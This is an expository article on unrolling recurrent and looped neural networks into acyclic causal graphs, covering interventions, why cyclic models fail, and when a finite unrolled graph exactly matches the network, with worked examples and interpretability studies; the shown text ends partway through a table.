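# Unrolling recurrent networks into causal graphs over time, and when the result is exact

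## What is a recurrent network, and why is its causal graph cyclic?

A recurrent network is a neural network that processes a sequence by applying the same rule at each step. Neural networks consist of many units that each compute a number from the values of other units, and numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. In a recurrent network, some connections feed back, so a unit's value depends on what the network computed at an earlier step. A graph that shows each unit as a dot and each dependency as an arrow therefore contains cycles, which are loops of arrows. This is a problem because the standard theory of cause and effect uses such graphs but mostly assumes they have no cycles. The usual solution is unrolling, which gives every unit a separate variable at each time step and produces a causal graph without cycles.

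### One rule, applied at every step

One step of a recurrent network computes

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t; W)

The subscript t counts time steps. The hidden state h_t is everything the network carries from one time step to the next, usually one or more long lists of numbers. The input x_t is whatever arrives at step t, for instance one word in numerical form. W stands for all the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed while h and x change, which is why W is written after a semicolon. With the weights fixed, the transition function f maps the current hidden state and input to the next hidden state. Given a starting state h_0 and a sequence of inputs, f produces h_1, then h_2 from h_1, and so on.

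The textbook case is a network that Elman published in 1990. It multiplies the previous hidden state by a weight matrix, U, and the current input by another, A, then passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function g, so that h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + A x_t). A third matrix turns h_t into an output. Without the term U h_{t-1}, this would be an ordinary feedforward network, in which values travel only from input to output. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define recurrent networks by the kind of cycle this term creates, in which some unit's value depends, directly or through other units, on its own earlier output. The rule sets no limit on how far back this dependence reaches, so the first input can still affect the hidden state hundreds of steps later.

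Transformers, which process the whole text together instead of carrying a summary forward, displaced recurrent networks in most language work, but some newer models use recurrence again. In a state-space layer, the update is nearly linear. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for the earlier Mamba-2 layer as h_t = α_t h_{t-1} + γ_t B_t x_t, where α_t lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the old state survives. The coefficients depend on the current input, so they change from word to word, but the same function computes them each time, and the whole update is still one f with one W. Some large production models now use layers of this general family. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026, has 93 layers in its text backbone. By Raschka's count in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of them use Kimi Delta Attention, which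 *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes as working with the finite memory of a recurrent network.

Other models loop over depth instead of over text. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times to one evolving state, an idea that *Looped World Models* (2026) traces to the Universal Transformer of 2019. Here t counts passes through the block, not positions in the text. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs. An Ouro-style model runs a stack of 28 layers four times. A Huginn-style model encodes the prompt with 8 ordinary layers, runs a 12-layer core eight times, feeding in the encoded prompt before every pass, and finishes with 8 more ordinary layers. Both store 28 layers and execute 112. In the notation above, x_t is the same at every step in the Huginn design and absent in the Ouro design. A system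 named Coconut, described in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), instead feeds the model's hidden state back as the next input, where an ordinary language model would first choose a word.

### A network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes. The equations are assignments, so they run in only one direction. If Y = 2X, setting X to 3 makes Y equal to 6, but setting Y to 6 does not change X. The model's graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) draws an arrow from X to Y exactly when, for some setting of all the other variables, changing X alone changes the result of Y's equation. A connection with zero weight therefore adds no arrow.

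An intervention replaces equations. In the most common kind, an experimenter replaces the equation for X with a constant, leaves every other equation unchanged, and solves the equations again. Setting X to 1 is written do(X = 1). In the graph, this deletes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. Geiger and colleagues also allow the replacement to be another function, which they call a soft intervention. In a network, an experimenter can set a unit or hidden state to a chosen value at one or more chosen time steps (an activation intervention), or change a weight, which changes the transition function at every step that uses it (a weight intervention).

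In medicine or economics, the equations are the hard part, because researchers have to infer them from data under assumptions that critics can dispute. A network's equations are in its code and weight file. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) therefore treat the step from network to causal model as trivial and do not try to discover which way the arrows point. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, because an experimenter can measure and set a network's smallest variables with perfect precision.

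This certainty covers only the network's computation. Whether one input word caused another depends on whoever wrote the text, unless the network takes its own previous output as its next input. In that case, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out, the inputs do cause one another. Having all of a network's equations also doesn't mean we understand it. Geiger and colleagues start by observing that people already have all the low-level causal facts about a network and still cannot follow what it does.

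### Dropping the time index

Without its subscripts, Elman's rule becomes h = g(U h + A x), with h on both sides. If units 1 and 2 feed each other, each is a direct cause of the other, so the graph has an arrow in each direction. This graph, with one node per variable and no time index, is called the rolled graph. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that a causal model placed directly on a recurrent network has feedback loops and may not determine a unique probability distribution, so they work with the unrolled version.

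The subscripts make the equation a rule for computing new values from old ones. Leaving them out turns it into a requirement that h be a fixed point, meaning a state that the rule maps to itself. The rule may have no fixed point, and even if it has one, the network may never reach it.

Two binary variables are enough to show the trouble. Let

X = NOT Y, Y = X

If X is 1, then Y is 1 by the second equation, so X is 0 by the first. If X is 0, then Y is 0, so X is 1. No pair of values therefore satisfies both equations. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, obtain these equations as one case of a slightly larger example, in which a random bit u decides whether the NOT is present. When u is 1, they get the equations above, which have no solution. When u is 0, the two variables copy each other, and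 the equations have two solutions, (0,0) and (1,1), but don't determine which one occurs. Neither problem can arise in a graph without loops, because one can compute the variables in causal order and each gets exactly one value.

Now let every variable respond one step late:

X_{t+1} = NOT Y_t, Y_{t+1} = X_t

If X and Y both start at 0, the pair (X, Y) goes from (0,0) to (1,0), (1,1), (0,1) and back to (0,0), then repeats. All four possible states lie on this cycle, so every starting state leads to one definite sequence. The contradiction came from requiring X and Y to satisfy both equations at the same instant, not from the mechanism itself.

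Even when the timeless equations have exactly one solution, that solution may not describe how the network runs. Ferradini and colleagues give the example of a loop over the values 0, 1 and 2, with a = 2b mod 3 and b = a, where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. Its only solution is a = b = 0. With a one-step delay, however, a run that begins at (a, b) = (1,1) moves to (2,1), (2,2), (1,2) and back to (1,1). Of the nine possible starting states, only (0,0) matches the solution, and the other eight cycle forever without reaching it.

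Interventions make loops harder still to work with. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, construct a model of three variables with random noise terms e1, e2 and e3:

x1 = x2 + e1, x2 = x1 + x3 + e2, x3 = −x1 + e3

Without intervention, the model has exactly one solution for every draw of the noise. If x3 is set to 1, the first two equations together require e1 + e2 = −1, which normally distributed noise satisfies with probability zero, so the model almost surely has no solution. If x2 is also set to 1, the model has a solution again. Checking that a cyclic model is sound therefore doesn't show that it will remain sound under intervention, and the purpose of a causal model is to study interventions. Graphs without loops don't have this problem, because an intervention of this kind only removes arrows. It cannot create a loop, so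 the altered model still has exactly one solution.

Ferradini and colleagues assign a unique probability distribution to every cyclic model that has finitely many values and is not inconsistent. They also supply a new test for reading independence off the graph, because the standard test, d-separation, can fail on cyclic graphs even when the solution is unique. This is an advance for cyclic models, but it is of limited help here. The framework does not cover the NOT pair on its own. In the version with the random bit, if u is a fair coin, their rule gives (0,0) and (1,1) a probability of one half each, as though u were never 1. When u is 1, a network with a one-step delay cycles, and the rule leaves this behavior out.

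### Aspirin and headache

Leaving out the time index can make a causal graph ambiguous even when the graph has no loops. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) argues this using a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is a graph of arrows without loops. The graph has two nodes, aspirin and headache, and one arrow, from aspirin to headache, which means that intervening on aspirin may change headaches afterwards. The absence of an arrow from headache to aspirin can be read in two ways. If the graph covers only occasions on which the aspirin comes first, no headache could have influenced the aspirin, so the missing arrow follows from the order of events alone. If the graph also covers occasions on which the headache comes first, the missing arrow implies that giving people a headache would not change whether they then take an aspirin, which is false. The graph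 doesn't specify which reading applies, so we can't tell from it what an intervention on headache would do.

Assigning a time to each variable removes the ambiguity. Aspirin at time 0 affects headache at time 1, which affects aspirin at time 2, so the three variables form a chain with no loop. Merging the two aspirin variables into one node creates the loop. Reisach and colleagues conclude more generally that, if causes precede their effects, a causal cycle between two variables requires at least one of them to refer to several points in time. A node in the rolled graph of a recurrent network is such a variable, since it represents one unit at every time step.

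The NOT pair with its delay has the same ambiguity. "Set X to 1" could mean at one step or from some step onwards, and the runs differ:

| Step | No intervention (X, Y) | X set to 1 at step 3 only | X held at 1 from step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| 3 | (0,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| 4 | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| 5 | (1,0) | (0,0) | (1,1) |
| 6 | (1,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |

Setting X to 1 once, at step 3, delays the cycle by a step, while holding it at 1 stops the cycle. Setting it once at step 2 would have changed nothing, because X was already 1. The timeless equations under do(X = 1) have the single solution (1,1), which matches the last column but not the other cases.

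The argument assumes that causes precede effects, and not everyone wants to assume this. Reisach and colleagues quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl's objection that relying on temporal information excludes in advance any case where the temporal order is not well defined. The assumption is safe between the steps of a recurrent network, since the program cannot compute h_t before it has h_{t-1}. Within a step, the time index cannot rule out loops, because the hidden state h_t causes the output of step t and both carry the same index. The textbook chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks* describes ordinary connections as acting within a single time step and only the recurrent ones as crossing from one step to the next, so the order of the layers rules out loops within a step.

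Reisach and colleagues also concede that unrolling a cycle requires measurements at a finer time resolution and may change what the model means. They doubt that stock prices or gene expression, where interactions are very fast, would unroll into anything meaningful. The need for finer measurements is easy to meet with a network, because a program can record the hidden state at every step. The change of meaning is harder to deal with. The effect of a unit at step 3 is a different quantity from "the effect of the unit", and anyone who wants the latter still has to decide which steps to set and how to combine the results. If a network's designers define its output as an equilibrium, a state that the rule leaves unchanged, then the timeless equation with its loop is the correct description.

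## How is the unrolled graph built, and how should it be read?

To unroll a network, one copies each variable for every time step and connects the copies according to what the update rule reads. The horizon, T, is the number of steps the graph covers. Anyone who has the network's code can follow this procedure:

1. Choose the variables. They must include everything the network carries from one step to the next. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), for example, carries two lists of numbers, so both have to be in the graph.
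2. Make a copy of every carried variable for each step from 0 to T, and of every other variable for each step from 1 to T.
3. Draw an arrow into each copy from every value that its update reads. These values come from the previous step or, if the program has already computed them, from the same step.
4. Attach whatever comes from outside: the starting state, the inputs and, if the network draws random numbers, a separate noise variable for each draw.
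5. Give each copy its equation. The arrows show only which variables an equation reads, not what it does with them.

Take a network with two units, a and b, and one input, x:

a_t = 0.5a_{t-1} + x_t

b_t = b_{t-1} + a_{t-1}

Unit a holds a trace of the input that halves at every step, and unit b adds up the past values of a. Both start at 0, and the inputs at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 0. Unrolled to step 3, the graph has 11 nodes: four copies of a, four of b and three of x. With time running from left to right, the copies of a form a chain, and the copies of b form another chain below it. A slanting arrow runs from each a to the b at the next step. From step 1 onwards, an input sits above each a, with an arrow pointing down to it. There are four arrows per step, or 12 in all. Every arrow points to the right or straight down, so the graph has no loops.

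| Step | x | a | b | a, with a_2 set to 0 | b, with a_2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Setting a_2 to 0 deletes the two arrows into a_2, from a_1 and x_2, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The value of b_2 stays at 1 because it depends on a_1. Without the 0.5 that a_2 would have added, b_3 is 1 instead of 1.5. Unit a follows its usual rule again at step 3, so a_3 is half of 0, which is 0.

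The third instruction can produce more arrows than the definition by Geiger and colleagues, under which a connection with zero weight adds no arrow. A program usually reads the value from such a connection anyway and multiplies it by 0. The extra arrow is harmless because the equation still gives the right answer, but leaving out an arrow that the equation needs is an error.

### From a training method to a causal model

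People first unrolled networks to train them. In *Learning Internal Representations*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) credit Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with the observation that every recurrent network has a feedforward network that behaves identically over a finite period. They illustrate this by unrolling a network of two fully connected units, and they require the weights between successive layers to be the same throughout. Unrolling multiplies the hardware needed, but it lets them train a recurrent network with the method they had developed for feedforward ones. They assume that all units update together and that every connection takes one time step. They also express the ban on loops as a requirement that future states not affect past ones.

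Researchers studying reasoning under uncertainty developed a similar construction for probabilities. In *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation*, Dean and Kanazawa (1989) combined knowledge of causes and effects with how facts tend to persist over time, and encoded both in a probabilistic network. Kjærulff (2013) lists this model among the early uses of dynamic probabilistic networks, along with a system for adjusting insulin doses and another for checking sensors.

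Such a model is now usually called a dynamic Bayesian network. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Murphy, 2002) defines it as a graph for the first time slice plus a template that shows how the variables in one slice depend on each other and on those in the slice before. To model a sequence of length T, one repeats the template until there are T slices, then multiplies all the conditional probabilities together. "Dynamic" refers to the system under study, while the graph keeps the same structure from slice to slice. According to the manual for Murphy's software, BNT (2001), the user therefore specifies only the arrows within a slice, the arrows between two slices, and the parameters of the first two slices. For the network above, the arrow within a slice is x → a, and the arrows between slices are a → a, a → b and b → b.

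A recurrent network is a special case of a dynamic Bayesian network, in which each conditional distribution puts all its probability on a single value. However, a dynamic Bayesian network need not be causal, since its arrows may describe only which variables help to predict which. *Path Dependent Structural Equation Models* (Srinivasan, Lee and colleagues, 2020) explains what makes it causal. If each variable follows a structural equation with its own independent noise term, then unrolling the network to T steps gives an ordinary causal graph without loops. An experimenter can then set any combination of the variables' copies, for instance a_2 alone, or a_1 and b_3 together. For a trained network that makes no random draws, the noise terms drop out.

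### What the rolled graph loses

The rolled graph of the example has three nodes and four arrows: x → a, a → b, and a loop on each of a and b. *Inferring Causality from Time Series data based on Structural Causal Model* (Biswas, Sripada and Mukherjee, 2023) defines a rolled graph as having an arrow from u to v if the unrolled graph has an arrow from some copy of u to a copy of v at the same or a later time. *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* (Biswas and Shlizerman, 2022) proves that each unrolled graph gives exactly one rolled graph.

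The converse fails, because different networks can share a rolled graph. Suppose b uses the new value of a instead of the old one, so that b_t = b_{t-1} + a_t. The rolled graph stays the same, but b_3 becomes 1.75. Setting a_3 to 5 leaves b_3 at 1.5 in the original network but raises it to 6.5 in the altered one. It is easy to build the second network by mistake, by writing a program that overwrites a before it computes b.

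The delays also determine which inputs can affect a variable by a given step. In the unrolled graph, x_3 has a path to a_3 but none to b_3, so the last input cannot change the last value of b. It would first reach b at step 4. The rolled graph shows a path from x to b but not this delay. A rolled graph can also merge separate dependencies. In an example from Biswas and colleagues, one variable depends on another both one step back and two steps back, and a single arrow represents both.

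Rolled graphs are still useful as summaries. Both papers study recordings of neurons, and neuroscientists usually want to know which neuron affects which, not exactly when. The rolled graph can show this, including feedback between two neurons, while the unrolled graph behind it has no loops. Biswas and Shlizerman argue that the unrolled graph has no loops by ruling out arrows that run backward in time and arrows from a node to itself. But they allow effects within a time step, so two neurons could still affect each other in the same step. They have to assume separately that this doesn't happen, whereas a network's order of computation guarantees that it doesn't.

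### Choosing the grain

The example has one node per unit. A coarser graph puts the whole hidden state in one node, h_t = (a_t, b_t), which gives the chain h_0 → h_1 → h_2 → h_3 with an input attached at each step. This graph is correct but less informative. It has an arrow from x_3 to h_3 because x_3 affects a_3, but it doesn't show that x_3 has no effect on b_3. Intervening on a single unit is also clumsier. To set a_2 to 0, the experimenter has to set h_2 to (0, 1), which requires knowing that b_2 would have been 1 in this run.

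Murphy warns about the same loss in probabilistic models, where several variables can always be merged into one "mega" variable. If two binary variables evolve independently, each has its own 2 × 2 table of probabilities. Merging them gives one variable with four values and a 4 × 4 table, from which the two small tables are hard to recover. Merging also increases computation by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

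For a large network, though, a graph of single units may add little. If Elman's network has 1,000 units and none of its weights is 0, every unit has an arrow to every unit at the next step, which makes a million arrows per step. The graph then allows every effect between steps that the chain of whole states allows. It helps to draw single units when many connections are absent, or when the experimenter wants to set some units and leave the others alone.

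One can also go below the level of the hidden state. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) calculates a gate z_t, a number between 0 and 1, and a candidate n_t for the new state, then blends old and new. In one common form,

h_t = (1 − z_t)h_{t-1} + z_t n_t

If z_t has its own node, an experimenter can set it to 0 to make the unit keep its old value. In a graph that contains only hidden states and inputs, setting h_t to a constant can't do this in every run, because the old value can differ between runs. The experimenter would have to replace the equation for h_t with h_t = h_{t-1}, which is a soft intervention. Murphy calls variables like z_t transient, because they have no arrows into the next slice, and variables like h_t persistent. Only the persistent ones need a copy at step 0.

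### Removing hidden variables

Many studies concern only a network's inputs and outputs, and leave the hidden units out of the graph. The correct way to remove a variable is to substitute its equation wherever another equation reads it. In the example, b_3 = b_2 + a_2. Since a_2 = 0.5a_1 + x_2, and a_1 = x_1 when a starts at 0, removing every copy of a gives

b_3 = b_2 + 0.5x_1 + x_2

With a left out of the graph, b_3 has direct arrows from x_1 and x_2, which previously reached it only through a. The number of arrows into b grows with each step, and b_100 would have direct arrows from b_99 and from 99 inputs, so a template of two time slices can no longer describe the model. In a recurrent network, an arrow that skips a step is a sign that the graph leaves out part of what the network carries forward.

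Removing b_1 and b_2 as well gives b_3 = 1.5x_1 + x_2. The coefficient of x_1 rises from 0.5 to 1.5 because the arrow from x_1 now also includes the effect that passed through b_2. So whether an effect is direct, and how large the direct effect is, depends on which variables remain in the graph.

There is a tempting shortcut that gives the wrong causal model. Since b_2 − b_1 equals a_1, one can work out a_1 from its effect on b instead of from its own causes. This gives

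b_3 = 1.5b_2 − 0.5b_1 + x_2

With no intervention, this formula gives the correct b_3 for every input sequence, and it looks simpler because it omits x_1. If we set b_2 to 0, a_2 is still 0.5 in the real network, so b_3 is 0.5. The equation obtained by proper substitution also gives 0.5, but the shortcut gives 0, so it is wrong as a causal model even though it fits every undisturbed run. It fails because it uses b_2 as evidence about a_1, and the value of b_2 is no longer evidence of anything earlier once an experimenter has chosen it.

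Noise makes it harder to remove a variable from the graph. Suppose a random amount is added to a at each step. The amount added at step 1 affects b_2 through a_1 and b_3 through a_2. Removing a therefore leaves b_2 and b_3 with a hidden common cause, which graphs of this kind usually mark with a two-headed arrow. Observing b_2 then has different implications for b_3 than setting it does. If someone observes that b_2 is one unit higher than expected, they should expect b_3 to be 1.5 units higher, because a_1 must have been higher too. If they raise b_2 by one unit themselves, b_3 rises by only one unit.

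Srinivasan and colleagues study hidden variables that, like *a* here, affect the observed variables of the next step. In their example, an observed variable at step 3 still depends on its value at step 1, even given everything observed at step 2. Hidden variables from steps 1 and 2 both affect its value at step 2, so learning that value makes the two hidden variables informative about each other. To keep the observed model simple, they assume that each step depends only on observed variables of the previous step. A recurrent network with unrecorded hidden units violates this assumption. If one can run the network, the easiest remedy is to record those units.

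Removing a time step from the graph can hide a difference between two networks. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks of three and five units to shift a circular pattern of 0s and 1s two places to the left in two steps, and gave them a target only at the end. When the researchers forced each unit to be off by default, the networks always learned to shift the pattern one place per step. Without this constraint, networks also learned to pass through the complement of the shifted pattern, with every 0 and 1 swapped. Starting from 100, the first kind of network goes to 001 and then 010, while the second goes to 110 and then 010. The two networks are identical if the graph includes only steps 0 and 2, but their equations differ once step 1 is included, and switching on a unit at step 1 has opposite effects at step 2 in the two networks.

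### When outputs become inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave an early causal reading of neural networks. They start with a feedforward network, in which each unit is a function of the units in the previous layer. If we also treat each input as a function of some outside noise variable, the network is a structural causal model. A recurrent network unfolded in time is a feedforward network, so the same result applies. They then remove the hidden units by substitution and get arrows from inputs to later outputs, as in the example above.

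Chattopadhyay and colleagues measure how much each input contributes to an output by its average causal effect. To calculate the effect of setting an input to a value α, they take the expected output when the input is α, averaged over the other inputs, and subtract a baseline. The baseline is the average of that expectation over the range of values the input can take. In a recurrent network that doesn't feed its outputs back, setting one input doesn't change the other inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues can therefore calculate the averages and covariances of the other inputs once, from the training data, and reuse them for every intervention.

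Feedback from outputs to inputs changes this. Suppose x_1 is still 1 in the example, but b supplies each later input, so that x_{t+1} = b_t. Without intervention, b_2 is 1, so x_3 is 1. Setting a_1 to 0 makes b_2 equal 0, so x_3 is 0, and every later value stays at 0, including b_4. Rerunning the network with the recorded value x_3 = 1 would wrongly give b_4 = 1. The fourth instruction in the procedure treats inputs as coming from outside, which here is true only of x_1. The later inputs need arrows from b.

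Chattopadhyay and colleagues handle this case by simulation. They take each training sequence up to the chosen step, insert the chosen value, and let the network generate the inputs that follow. They then calculate the averages and covariances from these sequences. This takes more computation, because they have to run the network over the training data again for every value they test.

They applied the method to an LSTM they had trained on flight data published by NASA, feeding each output back in as the next input. On one flight, a slippery runway had kept the pilot from braking in time, and the aircraft accelerated sharply after touchdown. The researchers asked what had affected the network's value for lateral acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. They found strong effects from lateral acceleration, longitudinal acceleration, pitch and roll up to 7 seconds earlier, which they say strongly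 agrees with the flight data recorder report. They found no particular structure for a normal flight.

This is a useful demonstration of the method, but weak evidence about aircraft. It compares one unusual flight with a normal one, and the interventions changed values in the LSTM's simulation, so they show what the LSTM's prediction depended on, not what affected the actual aircraft. Agreement with the report only makes it plausible that the network had learned something relevant.

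The researchers also looked back only about 20 seconds. They found this limit by testing whether an output depended one-to-one on the inputs at an earlier step. An output can fail that test and still depend on some of those inputs, so older inputs may still have had an effect.

### A path permits an effect

If the graph has no path from one variable to another, the first cannot affect the second. In the a, b network, for example, no choice of weights could make x_3 affect b_3, as long as the update reads the same values. A path means only that an effect is possible.

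One reason is that effects can cancel. Two paths lead from x_1 to b_3. Both go through a_1, then one goes through b_2 and the other through a_2. If the weight 0.5 in the rule for a is changed to −1, an input of 1 at step 1 adds 1 to b_3 through b_2 and subtracts 1 through a_2, so x_1 has no effect on b_3. The paths still matter for other interventions. If a_2 is set to 0, b_3 is 1 when x_1 is 1. Without that intervention, x_1 affects b again one step later, at b_4.

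A trained network can also ignore an input that its graph connects to the output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues generated sequences of roughly 10 to 15 numbers in two classes and trained a GRU with a single hidden unit to identify the class. The first three numbers lay near 1 in one class and near −1 in the other. All later numbers lay near 0 in both classes and carried no information about the class. The GRU reached 98.94% accuracy. In its unrolled graph, every input has a path through the later hidden states to the final output. The researchers then replaced one of the first three inputs at a time with a random number near 0 and counted how many predictions changed in a million test sequences.

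| Input replaced | Changed predictions per million |
|---|---|
| First | 1,956 |
| Second | 9 |
| Third | 0 |

The third input was as informative about the class label as the first, but replacing it changed nothing. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method that scores inputs using derivatives, still gave it a positive score. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the GRU assigns a label without using the third input.

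That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Replacing the first input changed only about 0.2% of predictions, so the remaining inputs were nearly always enough for the network to give the same answer. The third input might matter when the first two are both uninformative, but the researchers replaced only one input at a time. The error figures are also puzzling, because average error rose from 0.01059 to 0.01072 when they replaced the second input. If this is the share of wrong labels, the network made at least 130 more mistakes per million. Only 9 predictions changed, which is too few to produce that increase, so the figure presumably measures something else. The zero in the table still clearly shows a path with no detectable effect, for those replacement values and with the first two inputs left intact.

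## Under what conditions is a finite unrolled graph exact?

An unrolled graph is exact if it gives the same values as the network for every starting state, input sequence and intervention in a stated class, up to the horizon. The class has to be stated because a graph can match the network for every input sequence and still give wrong values after an intervention on a hidden unit.

### Exactness and its three strengths

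Geiger and colleagues define what it means for two causal models to agree. Here, the more detailed model, M, is the running program, with every number it stores at every step. The other model, M*, is the unrolled graph. Two translations connect them. The translation τ takes a full list of the program's values and keeps those that have a node in the graph. The translation ω takes an intervention on the program, such as overwriting unit a with 0 after step 2, and returns the matching intervention on the graph, do(a_2 = 0). M* is an exact transformation of M if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

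τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_{ω(I)})

M_I is M after the intervention I, and Solve finds the values that satisfy a model's equations. On the left, we intervene on the program, run it and translate the results. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then solve the graph. The two results must be the same. Choosing an input or a starting state also counts as an intervention, and we can leave out of ω any intervention we don't want to ask about.

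For a network that draws no random numbers, checking whether the unrolled graph is exact means comparing values, not probabilities. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that every activation in such a network has a single value once the input and the intervention are fixed. Randomness enters only if the experimenter samples the inputs or the interventions.

A graph can match a network at three levels of strength. It can give the same outputs for every input, the same values under every activation intervention, or the same values under every weight intervention. To match weight interventions, the graph must also record that every time step uses the same weight, because each equation can contain the right number without showing that the numbers come from a single weight.

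Two programs can produce the same outputs on every input sequence but respond differently to interventions on their activations. Suppose programs P and Q both output the running total of their inputs. P adds each new input to the previous total, so s_t = s_{t-1} + x_t. Q stores all the inputs and sums them again at every step, so s_t = x_1 + … + x_t. For inputs 1, 2 and 3, both output 1, 3 and 6. If we set the total at step 2 to 10, P outputs 13 at step 3, but Q still outputs 6 because it doesn't use the previous total. P's unrolled graph therefore predicts Q's outputs exactly when there are no interventions, but it doesn't correctly predict the effects of intervening on Q's activations.

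Trained networks differ in the same way. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to read between 1 and 20 symbols, produce the same number of response symbols, and then stop. Using interventions, they found that the recurrent networks hold a count that rises as they read and falls as they respond. Two-layer transformers without position information recompute the difference from the whole input history at every step, as Q does. All the networks were more than 99% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them.

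*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows how common this is in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical functions. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and several algorithms even passed tests based on interventions. This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone who infers a short algorithm from a network's behavior, but less of a problem for an unrolled graph, because its equations come from the code.

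### Why unrolling works

An unrolled graph matches every activation intervention if five conditions hold:

1. The network runs in separate steps, and the graph covers a fixed number of them, T.
2. The graph and the network have the same starting state.
3. The graph includes everything that the update reads, which means the complete hidden state, the inputs and any random draws.
4. Within a step, the program computes the variables in some order, each from values it already has, and the graph follows that order.
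5. Each equation in the graph is the one the program uses, and equal arguments always give equal results.

The proof is by induction over steps and covers any starting state, any inputs and any activation intervention, including one that sets several variables at several steps. At step 0, the graph and the network agree because they have the same starting state and the intervention changes it in the same way in both.

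Now suppose that the graph and the network agree on everything up to step t − 1, and consider the variables of step t in the order the program computes them. If the intervention sets a variable, it has the chosen value in both. Otherwise, its equation uses only inputs, random draws, values from earlier steps and variables already computed in step t. These are equal in the graph and the network, so the computed values are equal too. The two therefore agree at step t and, by induction, at every step up to T.

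This argument also covers soft interventions, as long as the replacement function reads only values that the program has already computed. If it reads later values, it can create a loop. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the altered model has no solution, for the same reason as the NOT pair in the first section. Nobody could carry out such an intervention on a running network, because it requires a value that doesn't exist yet.

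The proof also works if each step has its own transition function. *On Efficient Adjustment for Micro Causal Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2025) likewise makes two separate assumptions, that the graph over all time steps has no loops and that causal relations don't change over time. The proof does require discrete time steps, so it doesn't apply to networks in continuous time, and it covers only steps up to T.

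In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) used a similar induction to verify a large program they built, a server that runs language models for many users at once and reuses stored intermediate results to save time. They wanted each user's results to be independent of what else the server is doing. They proved that every stored result equals what a fresh calculation from the same text would give, and that each step of the server keeps this true. By induction, the scores the model gives to possible next words depend only on the text so far. A proof checker verified the argument.

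### Leaving out part of the hidden state

A common error is to draw an LSTM as a chain of hidden vectors h_1 → h_2 → h_3 with an input at each step. This leaves out the second list of numbers that an LSTM carries, its cell state c_t. In the version given by *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), the updates are

c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t c̃_t

h_t = o_t c_t

The gates f_t, i_t and o_t control how much the cell keeps, takes in and passes on, and c̃_t is the proposed new content. The network calculates all four from h_{t-1} and x_t. The first equation also uses the old cell state, c_{t-1}, which has no node in the chain.

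Suppose two runs of a one-unit LSTM have the same h_5 but different cell states, and receive the same input at step 6. The gates and the new content at step 6 are the same in both runs. Let f_6 = 0.8, i_6 c̃_6 = 0.1 and o_6 = 0.5.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| c_5 | 2 | 1 |
| o_5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| h_5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c_6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| h_6 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

No function of h_5 and x_6 can give both values of h_6, so no choice of equations can repair the chain. The chain also mispredicts the effects of interventions. It implies that setting h_5 to 0 in both runs would remove every difference between them from then on, if they receive the same inputs. In the network, the runs can still differ because c_5 is still 2 in one and 1 in the other.

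A trained network can put important information in such a cell. In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) added an LSTM-style cell to a looped transformer, which then carries both its usual state and the cell from one pass to the next. They trained it to reproduce the successive rows of a simple cellular automaton and to recall earlier rows. When they swapped the cells of two runs, some of the recalled rows came from the other run, an effect that a graph without the cell cannot represent.

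Drawing the fed-back hidden vectors, or "thoughts", of models such as Coconut as a chain makes the same mistake, because each thought depends on more than the one before it. A transformer's attention layers also compute a key and a value at every position, and the program stores both in a cache. At later positions, the keys determine how much weight each earlier position gets, and the values are the information that gets combined using those weights. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes each thought as a function of the prompt and all the vectors fed back so far. The model therefore carries both the latest vector and the cache from step to step.

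Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tested which of these carries the result of a calculation. In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls in total. A second problem leaves 11 red balls. If the model finished the first problem using the red count from the second, it would answer 19. The researchers copied parts of the model's internal state from the second run into the first and checked whether 19 became the most likely of a fixed set of answers.

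In their main model, a small one based on GPT-2, copying the cached values from the last three or more thought positions produced the new answer in at least 98% of cases. Copying only the last position's values did so in about 20%, and copying the current hidden vector alone also had a much weaker effect. A pilot study let the number of thoughts vary and used 48 pairs of problems:

| Copied from the other run | New answer (of 48) |
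|---|---|
| Hidden vector only | 14 |
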